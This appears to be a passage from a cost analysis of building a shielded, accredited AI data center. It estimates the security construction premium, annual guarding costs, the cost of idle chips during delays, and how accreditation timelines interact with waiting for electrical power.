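The $13 billion for the facility may be too high. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* gives $11.3 million per megawatt of computing equipment, which comes to $8.8 billion here. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives about $4 billion for a 400-megawatt American data center, and at that rate this facility would cost $7.8 billion. A cheaper building would raise security's share of the total only slightly, because the racks make up most of the budget either way.

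As a first estimate, the security premium is $681 million, or 1.8% of $38 billion. This assumes a million square feet of secure space at $681 per square foot, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' added cost for a large, shielded American site at the highest threat level.

That percentage is too low, because it compares 2026 chips with construction prices from more than a decade ago. With the Defense Department's current office prices instead of those from October 2014, the model gives $1,382 per square foot. Data center construction has also become much more expensive. Groww's figure for 2020 was $7.7 million per megawatt, 32% below the one for 2026. If prices had risen at that pace since 2014, the $681 million would now be about $1.5 billion, though some of the increase comes from the heavier power and cooling equipment that AI racks need.

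Floor area matters even more than inflation. This cluster's data halls would cover 780,000 square feet at the thousand watts per square foot assumed for the 50-megawatt hall in the shielding example. The complete buildings would cover 3.7 million square feet at Abilene's density. A million square feet is therefore enough for the halls and some surrounding rooms, but not for the complete buildings.

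The model also leaves out the researchers' office, as well as reserves and supervision, which equal about a third of the construction cost. A strong shield could also cost more than the model allows for. The next table adds these costs step by step.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secured | Data halls only | Halls and adjoining rooms | Whole buildings |
| Floor area | 780,000 sq ft | 1,000,000 sq ft | 3,700,000 sq ft |
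| Stronger construction and shielding, $717 per sq ft | $560 million | $720 million | $2,650 million |
| Watching and guarding the construction, $666 per sq ft | None | $670 million | $2,460 million |
| Reserves and supervision | None | $240 million | $910 million |
| Shielding the halls at three times the model's price | None | None | $560 million |
| Researchers' office | $8 million (50 seats) | $45 million (300 seats) | $150 million (1,000 seats) |
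| **Total** | **$0.6 billion** | **$1.7 billion** | **$6.7 billion** |
| **Share of $38 billion** | **1.5%** | **4.4%** | **18%** |

The prices per square foot come from the Corps' factors and the office prices from Plante Moran. What to include in each column is an assumption. The high case probably overstates the cost of watching the builders. Assuming Abilene's level of staffing, with one watcher for every four workers, would cut that line to about $1 billion and the total to $5.3 billion, or 14%.

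So the "under 2%" figure holds only for a developer that secures little beyond the data halls and spends almost nothing on monitoring the builders. A developer that draws its security perimeter around whole buildings could pay ten times as much. Even so, the middle estimate for security is small compared with the uncertainty in rack prices. Between June and October, Bernstein lowered its price estimate enough to take $5.6 billion off the cost of 3,557 racks, more than three times the middle estimate for security.

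#### Yearly costs

Guards and inspections continue for as long as the site runs. No public source gives their cost at an AI campus, so the staffing numbers below are all assumptions. The prices used earlier still apply, at $250,000 a year per person, $1.2 million per guard post, and $2.4 million per zone for the draft SL5 standard's two-person rule.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard posts | $10 million (8 posts) | $24 million (20 posts) | $60 million (50 posts) |
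| Two people in each zone | None | $19 million (8 zones) | $38 million (16 zones) |
| Escorts, inspectors and shielding testers | $5 million (20 people) | $15 million (60 people) | $50 million (200 people) |
| **Total per year** | **$15 million** | **$58 million** | **$148 million** |

Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of a large AI data center, including gradually replacing its equipment, at $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment. That comes to about $6.6 billion a year for this cluster, so even the high case adds little more than 2%.

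The middle case needs about 240 security staff, which is more striking than the cost. Bernstein thinks the largest data centers need only eight to ten employees, which looks far too low unless the figure covers a single shift. But with so few technicians on site, guards and escorts could make up most of the daily workforce.

### What a month of delay costs

People who favor spending freely on secure construction often argue that delay costs more than the construction itself. If $25 billion of chips and other rack equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month costs $417 million. Two months cost $833 million, more than the first estimate of $681 million for the whole premium.

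The argument gets weaker as the premium rises. The premium equals the cost of about six weeks of idle equipment in the low case, four months in the middle case, and 16 months in the high case. A developer facing the high case might well accept a few months' delay in exchange for a smaller perimeter.

The monthly figure also depends on how long the chips stay useful. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* reports that large cloud companies write off AI servers over four to six years, which gives a range of $347 million to $521 million a month. Those are accounting lives, and the chips may lose value sooner for a developer that needs the newest ones. Epoch AI's model also includes the cost of the money tied up in the equipment. At its rates, the racks cost $500 million a month and the building around them another $141 million.

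All of this assumes that the chips sit idle in a finished hall until they are permitted to run. A developer that takes delivery only when the hall is permitted to run them loses none of the $417 million. Waiting can also help, because a hall that opens a generation later does more work with the same electricity. A Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many low-precision calculations per second as its predecessor while using less than twice the power. The price may fall as well, as Bernstein's did between June and October, although rising memory prices could just as easily push it up.

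The developer instead loses computing time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site $550 million over its life, which comes to about $360 million a month for this cluster. That is close to the cost of idle chips, but the two figures shouldn't be added because both measure the loss from the same unused months. The empty building costs another $141 million a month. A developer racing to build a better model before its rivals may value the lost months far more than the market would.

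Developers also need to be able to delay chip deliveries if accreditation runs late. SiliconANGLE advises buyers to secure chips through multiyear commitments for named quantities, because supply is short. A developer with such a contract may have to accept the chips on the agreed date or lose its place in the queue. The contract should therefore include the accreditation date and give the developer the right to postpone part of the order.

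A company with many data centers can also run the chips in an ordinary hall until the secure one is approved. Amazon could do this easily, since it plans to install 2 million Nvidia chips around the world in 2027 and 2028. But the racks would need a new inspection before they moved, so it would be simpler to leave the first delivery in the ordinary hall for good and send the next one straight to the secure site.

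### How fast companies build without these rules

A secure site has to compete with the fastest commercial projects. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that AI campuses took from one year (projected for Colossus 2) to 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power.

Such projections can slip. Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass one gigawatt in July 2026, but the campus's last two buildings probably came into use around the start of November. If overhead adds 30% to the power the computers use, the campus needed those buildings to reach a gigawatt, so getting there took about 29 months from land clearing.

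These times also leave out the search for a site and the negotiations over power, because Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows for the interior work, the racks and the network. In a secure hall, the shielding work and the wall inspections have to fit into the same period. Much of the direct delay from secure construction would probably fall in this period.

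AWS says it can now bring new capacity online in about a year, down from about 30 months, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. AWS uses a single data center room as its unit of measurement, and expected to open more than 20 a week in 2026. Factories do about half of the electrical and mechanical assembly while construction continues on site.

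Factory assembly could make a secure site easier to accredit if the accrediting official is willing to approve a design once and reuse the approval for identical rooms. But half of the assembly would happen off-site, as it did with the Moscow embassy's concrete, so AWS would have to guard the factories or inspect each module on arrival. AWS hasn't said whether its government regions will use the new method.

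The bank MUFG's *Inflection Point for AI Expansion Has Shifted to Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) forecasts a longer timeline, with 24 months for the construction that Nvidia's Rubin chips require. MUFG also considers energy a tighter limit on AI than chips.

### Accreditation or electricity?

If a site has to wait for electricity anyway, some of the time spent on security reviews adds no delay. IFP, an American think tank, says that a new transmission line takes ten years on average and that the largest maker of gas turbines is reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

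The table combines three possible dates for power with the fast and slow accreditation timelines, using Abilene's 16 months from land clearing to the first running building. It assumes that the developer starts the reviews and orders the power equipment on the same day, and that an ordinary site needs no reviews.

| Power arrives | Ordinary site opens | Secure site, fast approval | Secure site, slow approval |
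|---|---|---|---|
| Before month 16 | Month 16 | Month 22 | Month 43 |
| Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 26 | Month 43 |
| Month 40 | Month 40 | Month 42 | Month 43 |

With power already available, accreditation determines the start date in both cases. The extra six to 27 months would cost $2 billion to $10 billion in lost computing if they delayed the whole gigawatt, which is more than the middle estimate for building the security. When power takes 40 months, accreditation adds only two or three months, because the developer can finish plan reviews, construction and building approval while it waits. System authorization must still follow once power arrives, because nobody can fully test racks without electricity.

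Slow approval is still the larger risk for most projects, because AI companies rarely accept a 40-month wait for power. They look for sites that already have it, or install their own generators within a year or two. The sooner they get power, the more of the accreditation time delays the opening. A private developer that approved its own building in three months would open in month 19 if power were available, and electricity would set the opening date more often than security.

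Amazon's existing regions and customers should put it near the fast end of the range. At Amazon's June conference, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency had cut the time it takes to buy technology from 12–24 months to under six, which could shorten the wait for a contract but not for an inspection. AWS also says that changing how it routes power and places computing work frees 750 megawatts a year at sites it already owns. That is more than half of the planned government expansion, though most of it is presumably in ordinary data halls that AWS would have to convert.

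IFP argues that developers underinvest in security because they are racing each other. Since electricity is scarce, it proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with financing power plants to companies that commit to strong security. Based on the figures here, this trade could work. If a month of computing is worth $360 million to the developer, getting power five months sooner would pay for all the secure construction in the middle case. The offer would be worth much less if security approvals then took longer than getting power would have taken without it.
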